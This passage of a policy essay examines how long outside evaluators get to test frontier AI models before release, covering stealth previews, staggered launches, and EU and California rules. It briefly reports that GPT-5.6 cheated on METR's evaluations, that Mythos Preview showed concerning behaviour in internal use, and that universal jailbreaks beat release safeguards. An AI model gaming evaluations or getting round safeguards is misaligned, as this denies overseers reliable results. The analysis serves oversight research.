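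The time evaluators get has not declined steadily since the start of 2025. METR had about 5 business days with GPT-4.5, 10 to 15 with o3, 17 before its first results on GPT-5 and 8 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. With Anthropic's models, its time rose from about 5 business days for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 10 for Mythos 5.1.

The figures for UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models are five business days, then six, three and none, which looks more like a decline. But they omit models the institute tested in between, including Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5. Anthropic reports that the institute ran tests on simulated computer networks for both. The institute got no time with the last model in the series because access was refused, not because the launch schedule was tighter.

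The published figures are too few, and vary too much between evaluators, to confirm that evaluators generally got less time during 2026. The testers who spoke to Axios may well be right about their own cases, and developers could have shortened many other testing periods that neither they nor the evaluators reported.

The entries show that short testing windows are common. Of the 16 since the start of 2025 that give a number of days, nine are for five business days or fewer. Only METR's access to GPT-5 reached 20, and METR sent its first results before the 20 days were up. Even a constant number of days would allow less testing over time, because more capable models need longer and harder tasks.

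### How to read a system card for testing time

It helps to search the whole card for each evaluator's name, because details of outside testing may be spread across chapters. In the summary of its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic mentions METR's findings but not how long METR had to test the model. It gives that figure, ten business days, some 35 pages later in a chapter on automated AI research. Other outside work comes under separate headings for cybersecurity, agent safety and alignment. OpenAI likewise spreads the outside tests of GPT-6 Astra over several chapters.

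Keeping a dated copy of the card also helps. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in September 2026, correcting some results and adding information about other products. The change log lists the edits, but a quotation from launch day may no longer match the current page.

The unit of time also matters, because evaluators may not test on every day they have access. In early 2024 Google gave outside groups access to Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks". Google said some groups worked full time, while others spent one to three days a week on the tests. A group that tested one day a week would do only four days of work in four weeks of access.

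The card may also list a tester that is not fully independent. Microsoft's red team spent several weeks on GPT-5 with more than 70 experts, a much larger effort than most in the table. But Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, as miclchen points out, so those weeks shouldn't count towards the time independent evaluators had.

The reader should then check which version was tested. Anthropic states that the results in its Mythos 5.1 card come from final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise, but also that external evaluators test different iterations, with and without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. METR had seven days with an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and Apollo had three days with what OpenAI calls a "near-final, representative version" of GPT-6 Astra. That description is more informative than "pre-release", but the reader still has to trust OpenAI's judgement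 that the remaining changes did not matter.

Safeguards can change even later than the model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify the final configuration. UK AISI's effective testing time on that configuration was therefore zero, however long it had spent on earlier ones. Transformer concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe. OpenAI also cited red-teaming campaigns with outside participants, which provided some further evidence, though it too came through the company.

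How an evaluator used its time matters as much as how much it had. METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Mythos 5 to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but the model did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR said it would need to develop more hard tasks to find a limit by testing alone, so extra days with the existing set would have helped little. In a case like this, a reader who knows only that the testing period was short may wrongly blame the lack of time.

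The most useful sentences are often those in which an evaluator lists what it did not finish. Readers can learn more about whether the window was long enough from UK AISI's note on its incomplete tests of Astra than from a start date. Developers have some control over such passages. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary for Mythos 5.1, although METR wrote the first draft and approved the final text. OpenAI had the final say over what went into its system cards, according to the Future of Life Institute. It is therefore worth checking whether the evaluator has published its own account.

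If neither the developer nor the evaluators state a duration, the reader should record it as unknown. A developer that gave little time has an obvious reason to leave out the number, but one that gave plenty may also omit it because it considers the dates unimportant or the contract keeps them private. Evaluators have more reason to mention time when they ran short, since they need to explain the gaps in their results. The undisclosed windows could therefore be shorter or longer on average than the published ones.

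### What a good disclosure would state

A developer could supply most of the missing information in a short paragraph. For the invented case at the start, it might read as follows:

> The evaluator started testing on Thursday the 4th and delivered its findings on Thursday the 11th, which gave it six business days. It tested an earlier checkpoint until Monday the 8th and the release version from Tuesday the 9th. It could run 20 attempts at once throughout. It completed one full set of tests, mostly on the earlier checkpoint, and did not have time to repeat them on the release version. The first outside customers received the model on Friday the 12th.

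The paragraph needs the evaluator's real name so that others can ask the evaluator to confirm the dates. It should also specify which safeguards were active, whether the evaluator could see the model's reasoning, and which conclusions rest on information from the developer. If the safeguards changed after testing ended, the developer should state when they changed and who checked the new version.

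A developer can disclose all of this without revealing how the model works or what dangerous answers it gave. The dates are already in contracts, emails and access logs. If a developer has a security reason to withhold a date, it can publish the number of business days instead and say that it left out the date.

The evaluator should publish the same facts separately, and should agree on this with the developer before testing starts. METR's dates for GPT-5 are useful because readers can count the days themselves instead of relying on a description such as "three weeks" or "four weeks".

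## Deciding what counts as a release when the launch is quiet

Counting the days of testing before a release requires a release date, which isn't always obvious. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that an evaluator had Gemini 2.5 Pro for three to five weeks before release. Google opened that model to the public on 25 March 2025 but called it "experimental", with a finished version to follow. If the release was on 25 March, the evaluator tested the model before the public could use it, but if the release was the finished version, the whole test could have taken place while the public was already using the model.

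### An experimental model with hundreds of millions of users

TIME reported that Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro to all of its hundreds of millions of free users within days of the launch. Google published a model card 22 days after the launch, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April, 34 days after the launch, it published details of specific tests, which showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking.

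Google shared the model with UK AISI only after its public release, although it had given the institute earlier Gemini models (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers. TIME gives no dates for their testing, so one of them may be the evaluator that had three to five weeks.

Tulsee Doshi, who runs the Gemini product, said that Google had already done its safety tests. She described an experimental rollout as a limited release to collect feedback, and said the model card would come with the production launch. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, reports that Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. Some models never get past that stage, such as Gemini 2.0 Pro, which was released "as an experimental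 model only", according to a footnote in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* list.

Whether or not Google broke its voluntary commitments, the label let it delay the safety report without delaying public use. Doshi's reasoning would suit a trial with a few thousand users whom Google could cut off if something went wrong, but not a model that every free user can open.

### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

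OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 for software developers to build into their own products, but did not publish a system card. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying it was "not a frontier model, so there won't be a separate system card". OpenAI argued that its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks, according to Nolan (2025) in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

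No external evaluator is known to have had access to GPT-4.1 before its release. A developer can remove the whole testing window by declaring that no test is due, and that decision may stay in place after the circumstances behind it change. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025) reported that a month after the release, OpenAI offered GPT-4.1 to paying ChatGPT subscribers and made the smaller GPT-4.1 mini the default for all users, including those on the free plan. VentureBeat reported safety scores for GPT-4.1 when it reached ChatGPT.

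By then the public had been using the model for about six weeks, including two weeks before the launch. During those two weeks it was available under the name Quasar Alpha on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, noted that an OpenAI employee let the code name slip during the launch broadcast and that OpenRouter then confirmed it.

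### Previews under a false name

Stealth previews have since become common, particularly among Chinese developers. Z.ai previewed GLM-5 as Pony Alpha in February 2026, according to the Hugging Face article *GLM-5* (2026). OpenRouter's *Stealth* page lists four more from August to November. Union Alpha turned out to be Pareto, from a company called Unbiased, and Space Bunny Alpha turned out to be MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Crouton Alpha appeared on 3 November, and its developer was still unnamed after it had processed about a trillion tokens.

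The largest was Ox Alpha, which appeared on 20 August 2026. Anyone with an OpenRouter account could use it for free. OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* listing describes the model's strengths and warns that its anonymous provider keeps users' prompts, but gives no safety results. On 26 August, Z.ai confirmed that the model was its own, and it is now called GLM-5.3-Flash.

Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that use of the preview exceeded 62 trillion tokens in six days. That is over 3,000 times the maximum that the 600 test attempts in the earlier example could use under METR's token limit. The filing calls the preview "real-world invocation testing" "before the official release". An evaluator that had agreed to report before the official release could therefore have met its deadline after a week of heavy public use.

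A stealth preview does give outsiders a chance to test the model. The Next Web's *The stealth model that beat DeepSeek belongs to Zhipu* (Zhipu is another name for Z.ai) describes how CTGT, a research firm, tested Ox Alpha for censorship while it was still anonymous. CTGT needed no invitation or contract to do this, and it found that the model's restrictions were concentrated in seven topics, mostly related to Chinese domestic politics.

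But a public preview is a poor substitute for a testing window. An evaluator would have had only four business days, from 20 August to the day before the announcement. It would have faced the same safeguards as any other user, and would not have known whom to warn if it found a danger. It would also have had to send its test questions to an unidentified company that kept them, which is hard to justify for questions about biological weapons.

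### Stronger variants and updates behind the same name

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro together on 5 March 2026, but the system card covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) found no public safety tests of the Pro version, and no external evaluator is known to have had access to it before customers did. The pair had noticed the same gap with GPT-5.2 Pro, partly by accident, after spending $6,000 running a biology benchmark on the Pro version instead of the standard one, which it noticeably outperformed.

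They later corrected part of their argument. The gap went back at least to o3-pro, and others had already pointed it out. More importantly, a Pro model is probably not a separate model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes the Pro version as a setting that uses "parallel test time compute", meaning the model works on several answers at once. A commenter suggested OpenAI saw no need to retest because tests of the underlying model should already show that it is safe with any scaffold.

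That reply holds only if the original tests used a scaffold about as good as the one OpenAI sells. METR's work on o1-preview showed how much a better scaffold can improve a model's performance. OpenAI has accepted at least once that such differences matter. It ran its biology tests on the Pro version of GPT-5 because the standard version was already close to a danger threshold and the extra computing could raise the scores. When a company releases a variant, an evaluator may therefore have had its full testing time and still have tested the weaker product.

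Mahajan and a co-author recommend that an existing organisation keep one to three people ready to run a standard set of tests on any major model that is released without a substantial system card. The results would come too late to affect the launch, but customers and other researchers would have some of them within days.

Updates made under an existing model name are harder to document because, if the developer says nothing, outsiders can only infer them from changes in the model's behaviour, which can have other causes. The nearest well-dated example is an update that OpenAI did announce. On 22 January 2026, it reported in its release notes that it had changed the instructions that set GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality, to make it more conversational. ChatGPT users got the new behaviour under the old name. No external evaluator is known to have tried it first, which may be reasonable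 for a change of tone. But a developer could make a much larger change the same way, and an evaluator's published results would then describe a model that no longer existed under that name.

### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can run a copy. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that users can then remove the safeguards and that nobody can recall the copies. A finding that arrives a day late may still help the developer of a hosted model, which runs on the company's own computers, but it comes too late to prevent misuse of downloadable weights.

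On the day Z.ai admitted to having made Ox Alpha, it said it would release the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash that night. No external safety evaluator is known to have had the model before the preview began. Yet Z.ai evidently could arrange a delay when it saw a reason for one. It had found that its larger model, GLM-5.3, was unusually good at exploiting software flaws. It held back that model's weights for about two weeks so that selected security partners could test them, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

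Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows that outside evaluators can make use of a delay between a model's launch and the release of its weights. The Chinese company launched the model on Thursday 16 July 2026 and promised the weights for 27 July, which left seven business days, according to the dates in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). UK AISI had planned to run its standard comparison only after the weights came out, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported. But on 23 July it and CAISI published a joint study, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). DeepLearning.AI reported that Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 tasks, while the best proprietary models averaged 20 with their safeguards off. If the result had been alarming, Moonshot would have had two business days,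 23 and 24 July, to reconsider releasing the weights.

Fast testing is of little use if the results stay private. A former American official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results "languish[ed] internally for months" because Commerce Department leaders could not decide what to do with them.

### Testing the developers' reasons

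Secrecy is the weakest of the usual reasons for a quiet launch. The Next Web observes that a company that hides its name can see how a model performs before deciding what to say about it. But the name may not stay hidden. CTGT published its identification of Ox Alpha on the Monday, two days before Z.ai's announcement. It had sent the model 11 short texts, in scripts including Thai and Arabic, and the token counts for all 11 matched those of Z.ai's earlier models. Competitors could also use Ox Alpha freely, so the preview didn't hide the model's abilities from them. Secrecy from competitors is also no reason to keep a model from evaluators who work under confidentiality agreements.

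The wish for unbiased feedback is a more convincing reason to release a model anonymously. People may judge a model differently when they know who made it, and using it for real work reveals faults that a laboratory test would miss. Still, Ox Alpha was free, so its popularity partly reflected its price. Programmers' feedback is mostly about how well a model does their work, and few would discover whether it could help someone make a weapon. A developer can have external evaluators test the model first and then run the anonymous preview, without telling the users anything.

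Small changes are harder to generalise about, but GPT-4.1 was not a small change from GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote on its launch page that GPT-4.1 "substantially improves upon GPT-4o" at building websites, and that paid graders preferred its sites 80% of the time. OpenAI's actual argument was that it had stronger models. This is reasonable for dangerous abilities, because if evaluators have tested a stronger model and found it acceptable, a weaker one is unlikely to be more capable of harm.

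However, a model's safeguards don't necessarily improve or decline with its ability. On StrongReject, which measures how well a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards, GPT-4.1 scored 0.23, worse than both o3 and the small GPT-4o-mini. It did much better, scoring 0.96, on a set of such attempts written by people. Testing o3 could not have revealed either of GPT-4.1's scores.

Developers can also fairly reply that a quiet launch may follow private testing, so a missing system card doesn't prove that nobody tested the model. Google says it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro internally, and external evaluators may well have tried some of the stealth models under contracts that forbid them to say so. But once a company has put its name to a model, it no longer needs to hide who made it, and it can publish the evaluators' names and the dates of their testing. If it doesn't, the testing time remains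 unknown.

### What the EU and California would call a release

In European law, the relevant event is "placing on the market". Companies that sign the *Code of Practice* (2025) promise to give the EU's AI Office, which published it, a safety report on each of their most powerful models before then. Article 3 of the AI Act defines placing on the market as the first supply of a model for use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A free preview that Europeans can use would therefore probably count, and the Act makes no exception for a false name or an "experimental" label.

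A developer that says it was only testing may not be exempt. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not "testing in real world conditions", and Z.ai's own description of its preview comes close to those words. The preview would also be hard to call non-commercial, since Z.ai presented the usage figures to its investors as an achievement.

California's SB 53 requires the developer of a frontier model to publish a report on the model by the day it deploys it. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, copying or modification, which would cover a stealth preview if the law didn't exclude access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. This exception clearly protects a developer that sends a model to METR. It is unclear whether it also protects one that offers a model to the entire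 public and calls this a test, because the law doesn't specify whether the purpose that matters is that of the developer, who wants feedback, or of the users, who want their code written. If the exception covered public previews, any company could avoid the reporting duty by calling its launch an evaluation.

Ox Alpha would probably have escaped both safety-reporting duties simply because it was too small. Z.ai reports that the model has 18 billion active parameters (those used to process any one token) and was initially trained on about 30 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of arithmetic operations in training by multiplying these two figures together and then by six, which gives about 3.2 × 10²⁴. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses the most serious kind of risk, though it can also designate smaller ones. California's threshold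 is 10²⁶. Later training adds to the total, but it would have had to triple the initial figure to reach even the EU threshold.

SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model but does not specify how much change is substantial. A lawyer could argue that a Pro setting modifies nothing because the weights are the same. The EU code requires companies to keep their safety reports up to date and has a separate exemption for similar models.

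California may settle some of this as it implements the law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists choices the state still has to make, including which companies the rules should cover. The answers will matter beyond California, since New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. Neither definition helps much while a developer remains anonymous. OpenRouter's listing for Ox Alpha states that OpenRouter is not the model's provider, so a regulator would first have had to identify the developer, and the preview lasted six days.

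### Where the notice period should end

The 60 British lawmakers who wrote to Google about Gemini 2.5 Pro asked it to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible. That is a good starting point, but an agreement between a developer and an evaluator can be more exact. The notice period should end when anyone other than the developer and people testing on its behalf can first use the model for their own purposes, whatever its name, price or label. A programmer who gives Ox Alpha a day's work is using it for their own purposes, even if the developer learns from the result. Previews limited to a few named partners need separate terms, because the developer knows who has the model and can withdraw it.

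This rule delays useful feedback by the length of the testing window, and some developers will object to that. But it lets the evaluator report a serious fault while only the developer has the model.

The developer should tell the evaluator about a variant or an update, and start a new evaluation period, when there is reason to doubt that the evaluator's earlier results still hold. New weights, more computing per answer, new tools and weaker safeguards all give such a reason. For smaller changes, a quick retest may be enough. Running ten of the 100 tasks in the earlier example, with six attempts each, would take 12 hours. But 60 attempts could easily miss a rise of 15 percentage points in the success rate, so the retest should use the tasks closest to a danger threshold.

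Downloadable weights need a second end date, even if the public has been using the hosted model for weeks. The table applies these rules to the launches above.

| Model | How the developer presented the launch | When the notice period should end |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Experimental from 25 March 2025, finished version later | 25 March 2025 |
| GPT-4.1 | Launched on 14 April 2025 | Start of the Quasar Alpha preview, about two weeks earlier |
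| GPT-5.2 Instant | New personality on 22 January 2026 | No new period if a quick retest finds no change |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Launched on 5 March 2026 with GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 March 2026, after tests of the Pro setting itself |
| Kimi K3 | Launched on 16 July 2026, weights due on 27 July | 16 July for the hosted model, 27 July for the weights |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Announced on 26 August 2026 | 20 August for the hosted model, 26 August for the weights |

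An evaluator should have its contract define "release" to include anonymous previews. Suppose OpenAI had promised an evaluator ten business days with GPT-4.1 before "launch". The model's anonymous preview, Quasar Alpha, began about ten business days before the 14 April launch, so OpenAI could have kept its promise without giving the evaluator any access before the public.

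## Fitting tests into a staggered release

A staggered release gives evaluators more time if the developer waits for their findings before general release, but less if it gives them access only when the first customers get it.

Suppose the developer in the invented case opens its model to 20 companies on Friday the 12th and to everyone on Friday the 26th. The table compares this with a single launch on the 12th.

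| Plan | Evaluator's first access | Business days before first customers | Business days before general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single launch | Thursday 4th | 6 | 6 |
| Staggered, evaluator first | Thursday 4th | 6 | 16 |
| Staggered, evaluator and customers together | Friday 12th | 0 | 10 |

The last plan gives the evaluator four more days before general release than a single launch would, but no time before the first customers start using the model. That may be acceptable if the main danger is misuse, since 20 known companies are unlikely to build a weapon and the developer can cut off their access. It is worse if the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, because a model that deceives its users can do so at the first company as easily as at any later one.

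The ten extra days in the second plan are useful only if the evaluator keeps its access during the first stage and tests the version the public will get, including its safeguards. The developer must also be willing to postpone the second date. If it would launch on the 26th whatever the evaluator found, the extra days would give the evaluator more time to write its report but no more influence over the release.

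OpenAI tried a staggered release in 2019, when it announced its language model GPT-2 in February but held back the full version until November. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that the feared harms never appeared, probably in part because similar models were available by then. Developers mostly went back to single launches until the spring of 2026.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It gave the model to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, all for defensive security work. The model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and Anthropic decided not to make it generally available.

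Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, 30 American business days before the announcement, so there was time for a long outside test. The law firm Stephenson Harwood writes that UK AISI had early access, but the institute gives no dates. Its results were out by 14 April, when *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) linked to them. The institute probably started testing before the announcement, since its middle tier of testing takes one to two weeks.

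The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It failed to complete a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer checkpoint the institute tested in May completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. The institute could therefore correct its assessment of the model's abilities before general customers had access.

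It is less clear what CAISI tested, and the dates of any evaluation are not public. Anthropic briefed senior American officials on the model's full capabilities before any external release, according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*, but that does not mean CAISI tested the model.

Restricted use can also reveal behaviour that a short test misses. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before using it more widely inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use. This supports a staggered release if someone monitors the model during the first stage. Anthropic could watch its own staff's use closely, but a developer may see much less of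 what happens inside a customer's systems.

### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of security partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch.

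Three days later, on a Friday, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) that officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow problem.

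The two sides still disagree about how serious the problem was. Anthropic says that several less capable models, already public, could do the same things. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports a claim that Amazon and five other companies unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Without the original report, outsiders cannot tell which account is more accurate.

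Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, and says it stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government let some American organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days offline. The licence requirement ended only after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

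CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic does not say whether CAISI tested the old ones before the launch or only after the withdrawal. The withdrawal left 11 full American business days, from 15 to 30 June, to diagnose the problem and to train and test the classifier. This was more time than many evaluators in the earlier table had before a launch, but it came after the public had used the model for three days, and every customer lost access.

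Giving Mythos 5 to a few partners could not have prevented this, because that version had fewer safeguards and the partners' work could not show whether Fable 5's extra ones would hold. To find the flaw in time, Anthropic would have had to give outside attackers Fable 5, with its safeguards on, before releasing it to the public.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch. It knew it might have to stagger the release but did not expect officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. On Wednesday 24 June, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch. This was the first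 time the American government had made such a request before a release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*.

OpenAI opened the three GPT-5.6 models to about 20 government-approved companies on Friday 26 June and to everyone on Thursday 9 July. The delay was 13 days, eight of them American business days, counting 26 June but not the public holiday on 3 July or the day of general release.

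Comparing OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (26 June 2026) with its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (9 July 2026) shows which evaluators used that time.

| Evaluator | By 26 June | By 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| METR, Apollo Research, Irregular | Results in the system card | Same results |
| Four private red-teaming organisations | 16 business days of access, from 3 June | 24 business days |
| UK AISI | No results in the system card | Results on cyber abilities, alignment, monitoring and safeguards |
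| CAISI | Government previews for about a month | Further testing, no findings in the system card |

The delay therefore lengthened the private red-teamers' access by half, taking it past the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues consider enough for more thorough work. OpenAI gives no dates for UK AISI's tests, so they may have begun before 26 June, but the delay at least allowed the results to appear before general release.

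METR appears to have gained nothing from the staggered release. It published its report on the day the preview opened, after testing the final checkpoint, and had no robust estimate of the model's abilities because of the cheating described earlier. OpenAI's July card repeats that conclusion. Extra days help an evaluator only if it has staff free and a question that more testing can answer.

OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions while CAISI did its additional testing, according to Axios' *Scoop*. A source told Axios on Tuesday 7 July that the government had given the "green light". CAISI therefore had at most seven business days in the preview period, and OpenAI had one more business day before the launch.

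Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* reports that Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and that he called the government's technical capabilities "impressive". He did not list the changes. His praise carries some weight because OpenAI had objected to the process, but he would also need the same officials' goodwill for his next model.

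The two system cards allow a partial check. In July, OpenAI reported that the cyber safeguards of Sol, the strongest of the three models, blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models, and that ChatGPT users could retry a blocked request on a weaker model. Neither statement is in the summary of the June card, but the tenfold figure compares Sol with older models, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI tightened the safeguards during the preview. On OpenAI's own test set, its monitoring system caught 81.6% of dangerous cybersecurity cases in June and 80.6% in July, so any improvement must be in something this test doesn't measure.

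The clearest documented benefit is repeated testing of safeguards. The private red-teamers could see how the safeguards classified each request, which a real attacker could not. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before general release. UK AISI reported ways around the safeguards, OpenAI tried to block them, and the institute tested again. A single launch after a few days of testing usually leaves time for at most one such round.

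OpenAI said the process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and people defending computer systems. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called the preview a short-term step towards a repeatable process. OpenAI's strongest objection is the one about defenders. If GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking, as OpenAI's tests suggested, each day of delay left some flaws unfixed. Still, the delay was short, and some defenders could have been among the first 20 companies.

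### Choosing the first group

Anthropic chose the partners for Mythos Preview itself and named 11 of them. For GPT-5.6, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that OpenAI proposed names and the government gave feedback (*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* notes that OpenAI did not disclose the companies' names or what kinds of organisations they were.

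This secrecy makes favouritism hard to rule out. A company in the first group had almost two weeks with a model that its competitors could not buy, and could look for flaws in its own software before others did. Critics told Fortune (Roytburg and Nolan) that an informal system without published criteria or appeals lets the government discriminate between companies. There is no public evidence that it did so here, but a company that asked for access and got no answer could not have found out why.

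A developer can reduce the problem by publishing its selection criteria before the preview and the names of the participants afterwards. It can justify including hospitals, power companies or the maintainers of widely used software by what they need to protect. "Trusted partner" is a weaker reason because outsiders can't check it.

The first customers cannot replace evaluators, and neither can the users of a stealth preview. Twenty companies doing their normal work can show whether the safeguards get in the way of legitimate users, which OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview, but they cannot show whether an attacker could get past the safeguards.

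Developers may also overlook people who had the model before the official first group. On the day of general release, the head of one AI company wrote that he had been testing GPT-5.6 "for months". If that is true and his version was similar, he had it before the private red-teamers got access on 3 June. Someone arranging a test should ask about such early users too.

### Letting evaluators in first

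Evaluators should start testing before the first group gets access and continue until general release. That way they can catch serious faults while the model is still inside the company and check the fixes later. The private red-teamers for GPT-5.6 had a schedule close to this.

A staggered release goes wrong when a developer leaves an evaluator out of testing before the limited launch, as Anthropic did with UK AISI and Claude Mythos 5.1. Only approved partners got that model, with relaxed safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic gave no public explanation and released Fable 5.1 the same day as Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

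Evaluators who get access at the same time as the first customers also lose bargaining power. By then the developer has announced the model, praised it and promised wider access within weeks, so a request for five more days will look like a delay to a product customers are waiting for.

### Deciding what stops the next stage

OpenAI said the government supported its plans for a wider launch "barring any concerns" during the additional testing. That condition is vague, and no published rule specified which findings would postpone general release.

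In every round of testing up to the launch, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past the safeguards on many different forbidden requests. It often needed only hours to develop one. OpenAI worked to fix the methods that UK AISI reported, and general release went ahead even though the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

A few weeks earlier, the government had forced Fable 5 off the market over a problem that Anthropic considered narrow. At the end of June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for that model. The cases differ somewhat, since the administration disputed Anthropic's account and GPT-5.6 seemed slightly weaker than Mythos 5 at cyberattacks. Even so, a developer could not have worked out from these two decisions what would stop a release.

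Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The first criterion would help settle arguments like the one over Fable 5, because an evaluator can run the same requests on older public models. But nobody can use the scores to stop a release unless someone decides beforehand which score is too high.

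A ban on releasing any model with a universal jailbreak would probably block every powerful model, since Anthropic itself thinks perfect safeguards are impossible. A more practical rule would require that finding one take a minimum amount of effort. For example, general release could wait until a team of experts had spent five business days testing the latest safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. GPT-5.6 would have failed that test, because UK AISI found universal jailbreaks within hours. The number of days is debatable, but the developer and evaluator can at least debate it before either knows the result.

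The rule also needs a minimum time for fixes, so each new round should delay the release long enough for a fix and a retest.

### Settling who decides

Accounts differ on who made the release decision for GPT-5.6. Lutnick warned Altman not to release the model publicly without prior approval, according to Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6* (2026). A White House official told Axios that no permission was "required or granted" and that the companies alone decided on timing. The official cited the June executive order, which rules out mandatory licensing.

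Both accounts can be true in a narrow sense. The government had no licence to issue, but it had shut down a competitor's models less than two weeks before Lutnick and Altman spoke, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the government's use of existing powers "a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, also complained about informal licensing without consistent rules.

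The confusion also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. If GPT-5.6 had caused serious harm in its first week, OpenAI could have cited the government's tests, and the government could have replied that OpenAI was free to choose. Independent evaluators cannot provide this accountability. METR warned readers not to treat its GPT-5.6 evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR said OpenAI's review had not changed the evaluation's conclusions.

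An access agreement can name the person at the developer who decides on the next stage, and require that person to answer the evaluator's findings in writing before general release. This creates a record of what the developer knew when it went ahead, though it does not give the evaluator a veto. The public accounts of the GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 decisions include no such record.

### Preparing for leaks

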